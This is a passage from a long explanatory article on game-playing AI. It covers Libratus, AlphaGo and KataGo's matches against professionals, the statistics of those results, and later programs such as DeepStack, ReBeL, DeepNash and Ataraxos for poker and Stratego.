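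Programs that learn about their opponents have usually modeled a player's habits, such as folding too often, and changed their own strategy to profit from them. This change lets opponents exploit the programs in turn. Libratus's self-improver instead used the professionals' bets only to decide which missing parts of the game to solve. It then computed an approximate equilibrium strategy for those parts, which works against any opponent. If the professionals found a raise that Libratus handled badly and kept using it, their repeated use also flagged that raise for the self-improver to fix.

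When the self-improver solved for a new bet size, it normally included a second, default size so that it did not assume the opponent always chose the new one. Another version left out the default. Brown and Sandholm call this version riskier and "even exploitative", and Libratus used its result only if the opponent bet the new size most of the time. Brown and Sandholm also said in the question session that the program did not look at statistics about its opponents or at the cards they revealed. The claim about statistics can be true only of its decisions within a hand, because the self-improver counted opponents' bets.

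### Tests on small games

Brown and Sandholm first tested subgame solving on versions of hold'em with two or three betting rounds, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Both players could use only two bet sizes, which ruled out unexpected bets. The program solved a subgame once, when it reached the last round. The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies in mbb/game.

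| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgame solving | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability to less than a quarter of its original level in every game. Unsafe solving did best in the small game but made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in the large one. It is hard to predict when unsafe solving will make a strategy worse. In the large game, it lowered exploitability from 283.7 to 65.6 when cards were grouped into 200 buckets, and from 165.2 to 38.2 with 2,000. It increased exploitability with 30,000 buckets, which gave the best blueprint.

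The figures for the small game may be ten times too large. Brown and Sandholm's paper on subgame solving gives the same digits for that game with the decimal point one place to the left (9.128, 0.5514 and 2.258). Those values fit the paper's other results, where exploitability falls steadily as the number of buckets grows. The comparison between the methods is the same with either set of figures.

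The "safe" results above match a version in the subgame-solving paper that combines gifts and estimates and allows for errors in the estimates. Most of the improvement in the three-round game came from using estimates, which meant giving up the strict guarantee. Methods that kept the guarantee helped much less, reaching between 233 and 252 mbb/game.

Estimates alone did not always help. In the large two-round game they scored 30.1 mbb/game, where lower is better, compared with 19.5 for strict Maxmargin. The solver had treated the estimates as exact. If it estimated that one hand was worth 1 and another 10, it would reject a strategy that let the first earn 1.01, even if that strategy cut the second from 10 to 0. Brown and Sandholm corrected this by treating each alternative payoff as a random number centered on the estimate, and the score fell to 10.5.

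Another experiment measured how much rounding an opponent's bets weakened the program. The game had two betting rounds, and the opponent could bet half, three-quarters or all of the pot. The program's abstraction left out the three-quarters bet. With the best known rounding method, the program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/game, about twice what a player who always folds would lose. Nested safe solving reduced it to 119, and nested unsafe solving to 148. Nearly all of the improvement here came from responding to the exact bet instead of a rounded one, and safety added a little more.

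Few real opponents could find a flaw worth 1,465 mbb/game, and the early rounds of Libratus's blueprint had many more bet sizes than this small game. Still, the experiment explains why strong players would try odd bet sizes against a program that rounds them.

### Tests against an earlier program

Brown and Sandholm then tested Libratus in full no-limit hold'em against their own program Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer poker competition. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

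| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only bets that Baby Tartanian8 knew | 59 ± 28 |
| Full nested solving | 63 ± 28 |

In the test, the blueprint alone was not measurably better than the older program, Baby Tartanian8. With subgame solving, Libratus clearly won. Its margin was much larger than the 12 and 24 mbb/game by which Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals in the competition. Libratus's advantage therefore came mainly from the calculations it made during play.

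Baby Tartanian8 rounded unfamiliar bets, so Libratus might have won just by betting amounts that its opponent handled badly. In the third row's test, Libratus used only bets in Baby Tartanian8's own abstraction and still won by 59 mbb/game. The full method won by 4 mbb/game more, a difference far too small to separate from luck.

The second row shows that a strategy that is worse in the game-theoretic sense can get a better match result. The blueprint gave small probabilities to some actions only because training had not run long enough to eliminate them. Removing these actions improved the score against a program that did not adapt, but made the strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. Libratus mostly used a more robust version of this step in the first two rounds and skipped it in the last two.

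These matches do not show whether the solver also made Libratus harder to exploit. The evidence for that comes only from the small games.

### Computing time

Libratus ran on Bridges, a machine at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC). The program used Bridges both to prepare its strategy and to play, according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017). The whole project took about 25 million core hours, where a core hour is one processor core running for one hour.

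| Use | Core hours |
|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | about 13 million |
| Abstraction and blueprint | about 6 million |
| Nested subgame solving | about 3 million |
| Self-improver | about 3 million |

The blueprint and self-improver calculations ran on 196 of the machine's nodes (linked computers), each with 128 gigabytes of memory. During play, the solver used 50 nodes per game and ran a heavily optimized version of CFR+, which works better than Monte Carlo CFR when a game is small and the answer must be precise.

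Brown's slides list only 3 million core hours for training, at a cost of about $100,000, with no explanation for the difference from the 6 million above. At the same price per hour, the full 25 million would have cost roughly $800,000. More than half of those hours went to experiments and evaluation, so repeating the work with a finished design would have cost much less.

Libratus needed a lot of computing power during play, partly because it solved every subgame to the end of the hand. In 2018, Brown and colleagues introduced a method that looks only a limited distance ahead. They used it to build a no-limit poker program that ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and beat two earlier top programs.

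## How do we know these programs outplayed the best humans?

Versions of AlphaGo played 73 games in their four main tests against professionals and lost one. Libratus played a single match of 120,000 hands against top specialists.

### AlphaGo's matches

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, who ranked 2 dan on a professional scale that goes up to 9 and about 630th in the world. They played five formal games at DeepMind's London offices from 5 to 9 October 2015. Each side had an hour, followed by three overtime periods. A player in overtime had 30 seconds for each move and lost a period by overrunning. AlphaGo won 5–0. Fan won two of five informal games played with overtime only. After DeepMind announced the results in January 2016, Lee Sedol judged that the program had reached the top of the amateur scale but not professional level, and predicted that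 he would beat it by a landslide.

Lee, a 9-dan player with 18 international titles, was a much harder opponent. The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Each player had two hours and three one-minute overtime periods, and White received 7.5 points for moving second. AlphaGo won 4–1, and every game ended by resignation. After the third game, the professional An Younggil and the commentator David Ormerod concluded that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player. Lee then won the fourth. The fifth was close, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo had recovered from a bad early mistake.

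On 29 December 2016, an account that soon took the name Master began playing about ten games a day on public Go servers. By 4 January it had won 60 games and lost none, and Hassabis confirmed that it was a new version of AlphaGo. About 40 professionals had lost to it, including Ke Jie, the world number one, and the young Shin Jin-seo. DeepMind later disclosed that its operator had entered the wrong move in two of the games. Nearly all the games allowed only 20 or 30 seconds a move, a pace that favours a computer, and many opponents did not know what they were playing.

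Ke Jie played Master again in Wuzhen, China, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017, this time in longer games and knowing what he was facing. Master ran on one machine with four TPUs and won 3–0. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this does not mean that Ke nearly won, because AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points.

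### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" at move 37, placing a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Professionals seldom play one on the fifth line, so far from the edge. The policy network trained on human games gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Lee took an unusually long time to reply.

The search formula shows how a program could choose a move with such a low prior. For a move that the search has not yet tried, the exploration bonus is c × P × √(total visits). With the 2016 paper's c of 5 and a million visits to the position, the bonus is

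5 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.5,

which is as large as the difference between a 50% and a 75% chance of winning. A long enough search will therefore try the move. The low probability means only that a strong human would rarely play it.

An Younggil called Move 37 rare and intriguing, but he also admired Lee's reply and thought that control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. The move is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo could find strong moves that people don't usually play, but weaker evidence that this one move won the game. Lee's own assessment of the whole game, that he had never felt he was ahead, is more telling.

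### Move 78

Lee won the fourth game after taking territory along the edges and then invading the large area AlphaGo had built in the centre. Commentators thought he was losing until he played move 78, a wedge between black stones near the middle of the board. Gu Li, another 9-dan professional, had not foreseen it and called it a "divine move".

AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo played very poor moves from move 87 to move 101, and it resigned after move 180, once its estimate had fallen below 20%.

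Before DeepMind had published an analysis, Ormerod suspected that the tree search had missed an important line because the line started with an unlikely move. The formula supports this explanation. At the current position, with a million visits, even a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of 0.5. Several moves deeper, in a position with only 100 visits, the same prior gives a bonus of 0.005, and the search may never try the move. AlphaGo could therefore find an unlikely move of its own and still overlook an unlikely move by its opponent deeper in the search. Lee's wedge was already on the board when AlphaGo made its mistake, so it misjudged the play that followed.

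The poor moves after move 87 are typical of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. When every sensible line loses, a program that maximises its winning chances tends to pick moves that work only if the opponent blunders, and these often lose points.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

In July 2026, ten years after the Seoul match, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he received a two-stone handicap in every game. He lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

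The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and the organisers stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking. It ran on four RTX 3090s, graphics cards made for home computers, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a news item labelled as written by a language model.

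With a two-stone handicap, Black places two stones before White plays, and White receives only half a point of compensation for going second instead of the usual 7.5. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, counts this as one and a half extra moves, because Black gets a free move and also keeps the advantage of going first, which White's compensation would normally cancel. He values the handicap at about 18 points. KataGo's evaluations in *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* put each extra stone at 12 to 15 points, so one and a half moves would be worth between 18 and 22.

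A lead of that size is very large between strong players. At the start of the deciding game, Shin was 18.5 points ahead and had an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The estimate assumes that both sides will play about equally well from then on. KataGo won the first game from the same kind of start.

All three games were played with a handicap, but some headlines left it out. 서울신문 hailed a "human triumph" over the AI god of Go in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), and PC Gamer ran the headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Anyone who reads only the headline will assume that the players started level and that people have caught up. Lee Sedol had already beaten the program HanDol with a head start in December 2019, according to Smith's *Human vs AI handicap go* (2019).

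Shin's result was still much better than most people expected. Morse says FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who take two stones, and slightly fewer against the very best. If Shin's chance had been 10% in each game, he would have won at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. But Shin had five hours, whereas the online games allow a minute a move. Morse also believes the organisers had toned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. He expects them to make KataGo stronger for next year's match.

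Shin's tactics suited a player who only had to protect a lead. In the second game he chose a long, memorised opening sequence that filled a whole corner, which left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he mostly avoided fighting. One teacher, Morse, thinks that Shin calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, but that the program was better at judging which of several good-looking positions was best.

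The match suggests that, under these conditions, the gap between KataGo and the best human is somewhere near two stones. The scores are a poor measure of the gap, because a player who is ahead gives up points for safety, and both sides would have played differently from a level start. Shin started about 18 points ahead and won the last game by 11.5, so he lost only about 7 points of his lead. Morse notes that, taken literally, this would make Shin competitive if he moved first and White received no compensation, which Morse doesn't believe.

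### The poker matches

Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, lost to four professionals at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh in a match that ran from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Sandholm had built Claudico with his students at Carnegie Mellon. Its opponents were Doug Polk, then the top-ranked player of two-player no-limit hold'em, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Bjorn Li. After 80,000 hands, the humans were ahead by 732,713 chips, or about 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand (92 mbb/game). Polk said Claudico had played well in places but had also made bad plays, such as betting $19,000 into a $700 pot.

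The rematch was in January 2017. Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Kim, Les, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. Brown and Sandholm report that it won by 147 mbb/game and finished ahead of each of the four individually. The big blind was $100, so the margin in dollars is

0.147 × $100 × 120,000 = $1,764,000,

which agrees, apart from rounding, with the roughly $1.77 million that news reports gave. These were chips, and nobody lost that money.

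The two matches are an imperfect measure of how much the program had improved, because the human teams were different. Polk and Li, who did not play in 2017, had won 742,000 chips between them against Claudico, slightly more than the whole team's net winnings. Kim and Les, who played in both matches, had together lost about 10,000 in the first. But each player played only 20,000 hands against Claudico, so luck could account for much of the difference between the two pairs.

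### Why poker needs so many hands

The better Go player usually wins, but the better poker player can lose for days because the other side gets better cards. Brown and Sandholm give a P value of 0.0002 for Libratus's result, meaning luck would produce a result this extreme about twice in 10,000 such matches between equal players. That P value implies that Libratus's winning margin of 147 mbb/game is about 3.7 standard errors, so one standard error is about 40 mbb/game. Multiplying by the square root of 120,000, the number of hands played, gives a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds for a single hand, compared with about 5 in limit hold'em.

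Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, but the typical swing on a single hand was almost a hundred times as large. The effect of luck on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of hands.

| Hands | Range that luck covers 95% of the time (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±868 |
| 10,000 | ±274 |
| 80,000 | ±97 |
| 120,000 | ±79 |
| 1,000,000 | ±27 |

After 1,000 hands, a player with Libratus's advantage would still be behind about 37% of the time. If results varied as much from hand to hand in the 2015 match as in 2017, the humans' 2015 lead of 92 mbb/game was just inside the range that luck could explain. Libratus's 2017 lead of 147 was well outside that range, although its true advantage could have been anywhere from about 70 to 225.

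Both matches reduced luck by dealing every hand twice, to two humans in separate rooms, with the human's and the program's cards swapped. If one human held a pair of aces against the program's pair of kings, the other held the kings against the program's aces, and the shared cards were the same. Suppose the human with the aces wins $5,000, but the program wins $6,000 with them in the other room. The program has made $1,000 more from the same cards, which the first room's result alone would not show.

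Mirrored deals don't remove all the luck. One player may fold early while the other stays to see the last card, and a bluff may meet a strong hand in only one of the rooms. But good cards for the humans in one room tend to be offset in the other. The P value is calculated as if every hand were independent, without allowing for this, so in that respect it probably overstates the role of luck.

### Fatigue, prize money and overnight repairs

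The schedule was hard on the humans, who each played 1,500 hands a day for 20 days, or 30,000 in all. Claudico's opponents had played at the same daily rate for 13 days. The match had no control that would show how much fatigue affected the professionals, but there is reason to suspect it hurt them. They lost at 147 mbb/game, while the older program Baby Tartanian8 had lost to Libratus at only 63. Part of this gap might be due to chance, or to a style of play that happened to do badly against Libratus.

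The prize pool was $200,000. Each of the four humans was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of them. This rewarded careful play even when the team was far behind. However, the $120,000 averaged only a dollar a hand, in a game with a nominal big blind of $100. Nobody was paid extra for beating Libratus, and players had a financial reason not to help their teammates, since a player's share grew with their lead over the worst performer.

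The overnight repairs raise a different problem, because the self-improver meant that the professionals faced a slightly different program every morning, and a weakness they had spent a day finding might be gone. The humans could also study and adapt between sessions, so the arrangement was not obviously unfair, but only they had to do so without a supercomputer running through the night. The result shows how well the whole system played, including the repairs. Nobody knows how Libratus would have done over the same 20 days without them.

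A win rate that changes during the match also violates the assumption behind the P value. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this in a note. They argue that because both sides adapted, treating the hands as independent is "not entirely inappropriate", and they offer the figures mainly to give a sense of how much results vary. The average of 147 mbb/game still fairly describes the match, though it may not predict the result of a rematch.

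### Five games and 120,000 hands

The score of AlphaGo's most famous victory is, by itself, weak evidence that it was the stronger player. The table shows how often a program equal in strength to its opponents would score at least as well as AlphaGo did, if the games were independent. The last column gives the lowest true win rate that would produce a score that good at least 5% of the time.

| Match | Score | Chance for an equal player | Lowest plausible win rate |
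|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, formal games | 5–0 | 3% | 55% |
| Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 19% | 34% |
| Master online | 60–0 | about 1 in 10^18 | 95% |
| Ke Jie | 3–0 | 12.5% | 37% |

If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of five games almost one time in five. On that result alone, Lee could even have been the stronger player. The online games show conclusively that AlphaGo was stronger at fast time limits, and it is hard to believe that about 40 professionals who lost every quick game would have won most of the slow ones. Ke Jie's three losses support this, though they would prove little alone.

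Experts could also judge AlphaGo by its moves, because nothing in Go is hidden. Each side makes a hundred or more decisions in a game, and strong players can examine each one and see where the advantage shifted. They can also check the moves later with stronger programs. Observers were convinced after three games against Lee because they could study the moves; the score alone was too small a sample to be statistically convincing.

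Poker play is much harder to judge by inspection. A failed bluff may still have been correct, because what matters is how often the player bluffs, which can't be seen in a single hand. The evidence for Libratus is therefore its average result over 120,000 hands, which establishes a clear advantage over its four opponents in that format. Extending the result to other players relies on those four specialists' standing as some of the best at the two-player game.

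Neither kind of match measures exploitability, and people have since learned a trick that beats Go programs at least as strong as Master.

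## Can learning and search handle games with far more hidden information?

Libratus had to compute much of its strategy in advance, because its solver followed every line to the end of the hand and was too slow for the early betting rounds. AlphaGo saved time by stopping its search partway and using a value network to evaluate the positions it had reached. Researchers have since applied this combination of learning and limited search to poker, and then to Stratego, a board game with far more hidden information.

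### DeepStack: a value for every hand

DeepStack, built by a team from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, was finished at about the same time as Libratus. It plays two-player no-limit hold'em without a blueprint, using a method called *continual re-solving* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). Each time the program has to act, it solves a small game that starts from the current situation, uses the solution for one action and throws it away.

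Between actions, DeepStack keeps only two lists. One is its own *range*, the probability of each hand it could hold given how it has played. The other gives, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what that hand should be able to earn, much like the alternative payoffs in Libratus's solver. The program updates the lists by three rules:

- After its own action, it recalculates its range and takes the opponent's values from the solution it has just used.
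- After a new shared card, it removes the hands that the card makes impossible and takes the opponent's values for that card from the last solution.
- After the opponent's action, it changes neither list.

DeepStack never has to round an unexpected bet, because the lists don't depend on what the opponent bet and each new game starts from the true size of the pot.

DeepStack uses a neural network to estimate values where its search stops, instead of following every line of play to the end of the hand. One number per position is not enough in poker, so the network takes both players' ranges, the pot and the shared cards, and returns a separate value for every hand each player could hold. Because the ranges change with every iteration of CFR, the program runs the network again each time.

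Unlike AlphaGo's value network, which learned from the results of games, DeepStack's networks learned from solved examples. The researchers trained one network on 10 million random situations with four shared cards, solving each while allowing only a few bet sizes. They then trained a second network on 1 million situations with three shared cards, which they solved with the depth-limited method itself.

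DeepStack looks at most four actions ahead, which reduces the game from 10^160 decision points to no more than 10^17. It also considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything, which leaves about 10^7. A single graphics card made for video games can solve a game of that size in under five seconds.

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's errors are below ε and the solver runs T iterations of CFR, the strategy's exploitability is less than

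k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof assumes that the search considers every action. The version that played people considered only a few bet sizes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### The dispute over DeepStack's test

DeepStack played 44,000 hands against professional players and won by a statistically significant margin. In their 2018 paper on depth-limited solving, Brown and colleagues call these professionals "non-elite" and add that DeepStack never beat the best earlier programs, although its training took more than a million core hours.

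Two of the three critics built Libratus, so they had a stake in the comparison. But they object to who DeepStack's opponents were, not to the statistics. DeepStack's match supports the claim of "expert-level" play in its paper's title, but Libratus's match against four specialists in the two-player game is better evidence of superhuman play.

The point about earlier programs is harder to settle, because the two teams valued different evidence. Moravčík and colleagues used a technique that looks for profitable replies to a fixed strategy, which gives a minimum for how much the strategy can lose. Four programs from the annual competition, including top entries from 2016, could each lose more than 3,000 mbb/game, four times as much as a player who always folds. DeepStack was much harder to exploit. Both teams' claims can be true, because a program can be harder to exploit than another and still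 not beat it by much. The limit hold'em program Polaris, for example, lost to a near-perfect opponent by only a tenth of its exploitability.

### Letting the opponent choose what happens next

Brown and colleagues instead let the opponent choose one of several strategies for the rest of the game when the search reaches its limit. Each choice gives the position a different value. The opponent must make the same choice in all positions they can't tell apart.

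The variant of rock-paper-scissors with double points for scissors, where equilibrium values alone could not lead a search to the right mix, shows why this works. Suppose player 2 may still choose any of the three moves after the search ends. If player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, player 1 earns

- p − 2s against rock;
- 2s − r against paper;
- 2r − 2p against scissors.

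Player 1 can keep all three results at or above zero only if r = p = 2s, which gives the equilibrium mix of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. This works only if the opponent has enough options. If player 2 could choose only between paper and the equilibrium mix, player 1 might always choose scissors, which would lose to rock.

Poker has far too many strategies to list, but Brown and colleagues got very good results by giving the opponent no more than ten to choose from. For the second betting round, they used four versions of a rough blueprint, some of them biased, for example by making folding ten times as likely. For the first round, they started with the blueprint and repeatedly added a good reply to the program's latest solution. The opponent chooses separately at each decision point where the search stops, so ten options at 100 such points produce 10^100 combined strategies.

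This method let a strong poker program run on a four-core processor. The program still needed a blueprint for the values at the edge of its search and did not learn them from its own play, as AlphaZero had.

### ReBeL and Student of Games

In 2020, Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook introduced ReBeL, which brought AlphaZero's training loop to poker. Its central idea is the *public belief state*, which consists of the probabilities of each player's possible hands, given everything both players can see and the policies they follow.

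ReBeL treats poker as if a referee looked at the cards on the players' behalf. Each player announces what they would do with every possible hand, and the referee carries out the action for the hand they actually hold. The players don't see any private cards, but they can all calculate the same probabilities for them. This turns poker into a game of perfect information whose positions are sets of probabilities. ReBeL searches from these positions with a method such as CFR and trains its network on the values it finds. Fan and Farina (2026) credit ReBeL with uniting the search of Libratus with the learning of DeepStack in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*.

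Student of Games, published in 2023 by Martin Schmid and colleagues, used one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. It expands its search tree towards promising lines of play, as AlphaGo does, but updates the policies in the tree with a form of CFR. It learned chess, Go, two-player no-limit hold'em and the detective game Scotland Yard. It beat Slumbot, a strong public poker program, but was weaker at Go than AlphaZero, which is built only for games without hidden information.

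### Why these methods stop at poker

DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games all need a number for every hidden possibility. This is practical in hold'em because two cards from a 52-card deck make only 1,326 different hands.

In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces and secretly arranges them on the nearest four rows of a 10 by 10 board. The players take turns moving a piece. When a piece lands on an enemy piece, the players reveal both and remove the weaker one, or both if they are equal. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible arrangements at more than 10^33 in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Storing one four-byte number for each arrangement would take about four billion yottabytes of memory.

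Search can sometimes overcome the problem. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used new search techniques to build Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which each player sees only part of the board. The first strong Stratego program, however, used almost no search.

### DeepNash: learning without search

DeepMind (2022) decided that game tree search would not scale to Stratego and trained DeepNash to choose its moves with a neural network. The training method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, adds a penalty for straying from a reference policy. Physics Today describes a repeated cycle in which the program adds the penalty to the game, learns until its policy settles, and makes that policy the new reference. The penalty keeps the two sides from endlessly switching strategies to counter each other, and changing the reference gradually removes the penalty's influence on the result.

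DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in April 2022, and DeepMind reported that this ranked it in the all-time top three among human experts. Sokota and colleagues argue that the opponents were far from the best. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

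### Ataraxos: making self-play settle down

Sokota and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford built Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. They first released the work in November 2025, and *Nature* published it on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

Ataraxos starts from random play and, like AlphaGo's self-play network, uses a policy gradient method. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them. Its main innovation in training is to shrink the size of each policy update together with the strength of *regularization*, a pull towards random play.

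The underlying method, magnetic mirror descent, picks the next policy π by maximizing

(average value of the actions under π) − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, π_t).

KL measures how far one policy is from another and is zero when they are the same. The current policy is π_t, and ρ is a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random. A larger α keeps the new policy closer to ρ, and a larger η allows bigger updates.

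Matching pennies, a game simpler than rock-paper-scissors, shows why α and η have to shrink together. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads half of the time. Let x be player 1's lean towards heads, measured as the logarithm of the odds of choosing heads, and let y be player 2's. Close to equilibrium, one update changes them to approximately

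(x + ηy) / (1 + αη) and (y − ηx) / (1 + αη).

Squaring and adding these shows that the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², gets multiplied by (1 + η²) / (1 + αη)².

| Regularization α | Update size η | Change in squared distance per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | +1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | +0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01% |

Without regularization, the players circle further and further from equilibrium, no matter how small the updates are. Regularization damps the circling, but only if the step size η is less than about twice the regularization strength α.

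Random play is the right strategy in this game but a terrible one in Stratego, so α must become small by the end of training, and the updates must shrink with it. Using small values from the start would also be stable but far too slow, judging by the last row.

Over roughly 42,000 rounds of Stratego training, α for the move network fell from 0.05 to about 0.002. The learning rate, one of four controls on the size of the updates, fell to a twentieth of its starting value. When the researchers reduced regularization too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. When they reduced it too slowly, the program stayed weak.

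### Guessing the hidden pieces

Ataraxos searches before each move, but it samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces instead of listing them all. After self-play, the researchers trained a *belief network* on games between copies of the finished program. They knew the true pieces in these games, so they could train the network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time from what a player would know. The network can therefore generate whole arrangements that fit the game so far, and it generates likely ones more often.

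The search has four steps:

1. The belief network samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. If there are 20 legal moves, it samples about 50.
2. For each legal move and each arrangement, the move network plays both sides until 40 moves have been made in all.
3. The network estimates the value of each position reached, and the program averages these estimates for each legal move.
4. The program makes one more policy update of the kind used in training, but only for the current decision, and picks its move at random from the new probabilities.

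The updated probability of a move a is proportional to

(e^q(a) · ρ(a)^α · π(a)^β)^(1/(α+β)),

where q(a) is the average from step 3, π(a) is the network's original probability, and β sets how closely the search must stay to it. Ataraxos used an α of 0.002 and a β of 0.02. Suppose two moves start with equal probabilities under both π and ρ, and the search values them at 0.10 and 0.08. The better move becomes e^(0.02/0.022), or about 2.5, times as likely as the other, so the program plays it 71% of the time. It still plays the other often enough to be hard to predict.

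The search needed to stay close to the network to improve play. The network alone rated 2,095 Elo, and the full search raised that to 2,218. With β set to zero, the rating fell to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network that real opponents don't share.

The sampled arrangements are also reliable only if the opponent plays somewhat like Ataraxos. Unsafe subgame solving in poker relies on a similar assumption. The belief network's training included a technique meant to help with unfamiliar styles, but Ataraxos has no guarantee like DeepStack's, and nobody can calculate its exploitability in Stratego.

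Search helped Ataraxos much less than it helps Go programs. Its gain of 123 Elo points from search corresponds to an expected score of about 67%, while AlphaGo Zero gained more than 2,000 points. Elo understates differences in skill in Stratego, because strong players must take risks and so lose more often to weaker ones. Even so, most of Ataraxos's strength came from training.

### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

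Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos played 20 games against him over three weeks, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4, a score of 85% if draws count as half. If the two were equally strong and the games were independent, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games less than three times in 10,000.

The games were not independent, because Niemeijer could learn from each one. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, so he could keep using any weakness he found. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the team's archive of the games, notes that Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and the long schedule gave him time to rest and prepare. These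 conditions tested the program for weaknesses better than the single games DeepNash had played on Gravon.

Twenty games against one person cannot rule out a weakness that he missed. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship, against a wider range of styles. Players there and elsewhere noticed that it made bluffs people consider too risky and often put its Flag in a back corner, a spot they consider hard to defend.

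### Cost

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes | 16 H100 GPUs, then 4 for the belief network |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 7 days, then 4 days |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

The costs are Sokota and colleagues' estimates, and DeepNash's training time comes from a researcher's memory. Each cost covers one full training run and leaves out the experiments needed to design the program. Part of the saving came from a fast simulator, but Ataraxos also learned from about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash. It trained only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. The two programs never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no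 longer works.

### Three other games

Sokota and colleagues applied the same design to Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. They had not finished the belief network when testing began, so the first three series of 50 games used the policy network without search. This version beat the players ranked fourth and third in the world 29–17 and 36–12, with the remaining games drawn. It also led Niemeijer, ranked first, 26–21, but that lead could easily have been luck. The version with search then beat him 31–14 with five draws, even though he had practiced against a similar opponent.

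In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. The belief network's main assumption is correct here because the partners are copies of the same program. Ataraxos set records for two to five players. With two players, it averaged 24.65 points out of 25, using about a hundredth of the computing power used to set the previous record.

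*Dou dizhu* is a Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third. Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, the best earlier program, by 0.199 points a deal with search and by 0.152 without it.

The method needs a fast and accurate simulator to generate its training games. Zewe suggests the method could be used for negotiation or military planning, but building a simulator for either may be harder than training the program.

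### Is plain self-play enough?

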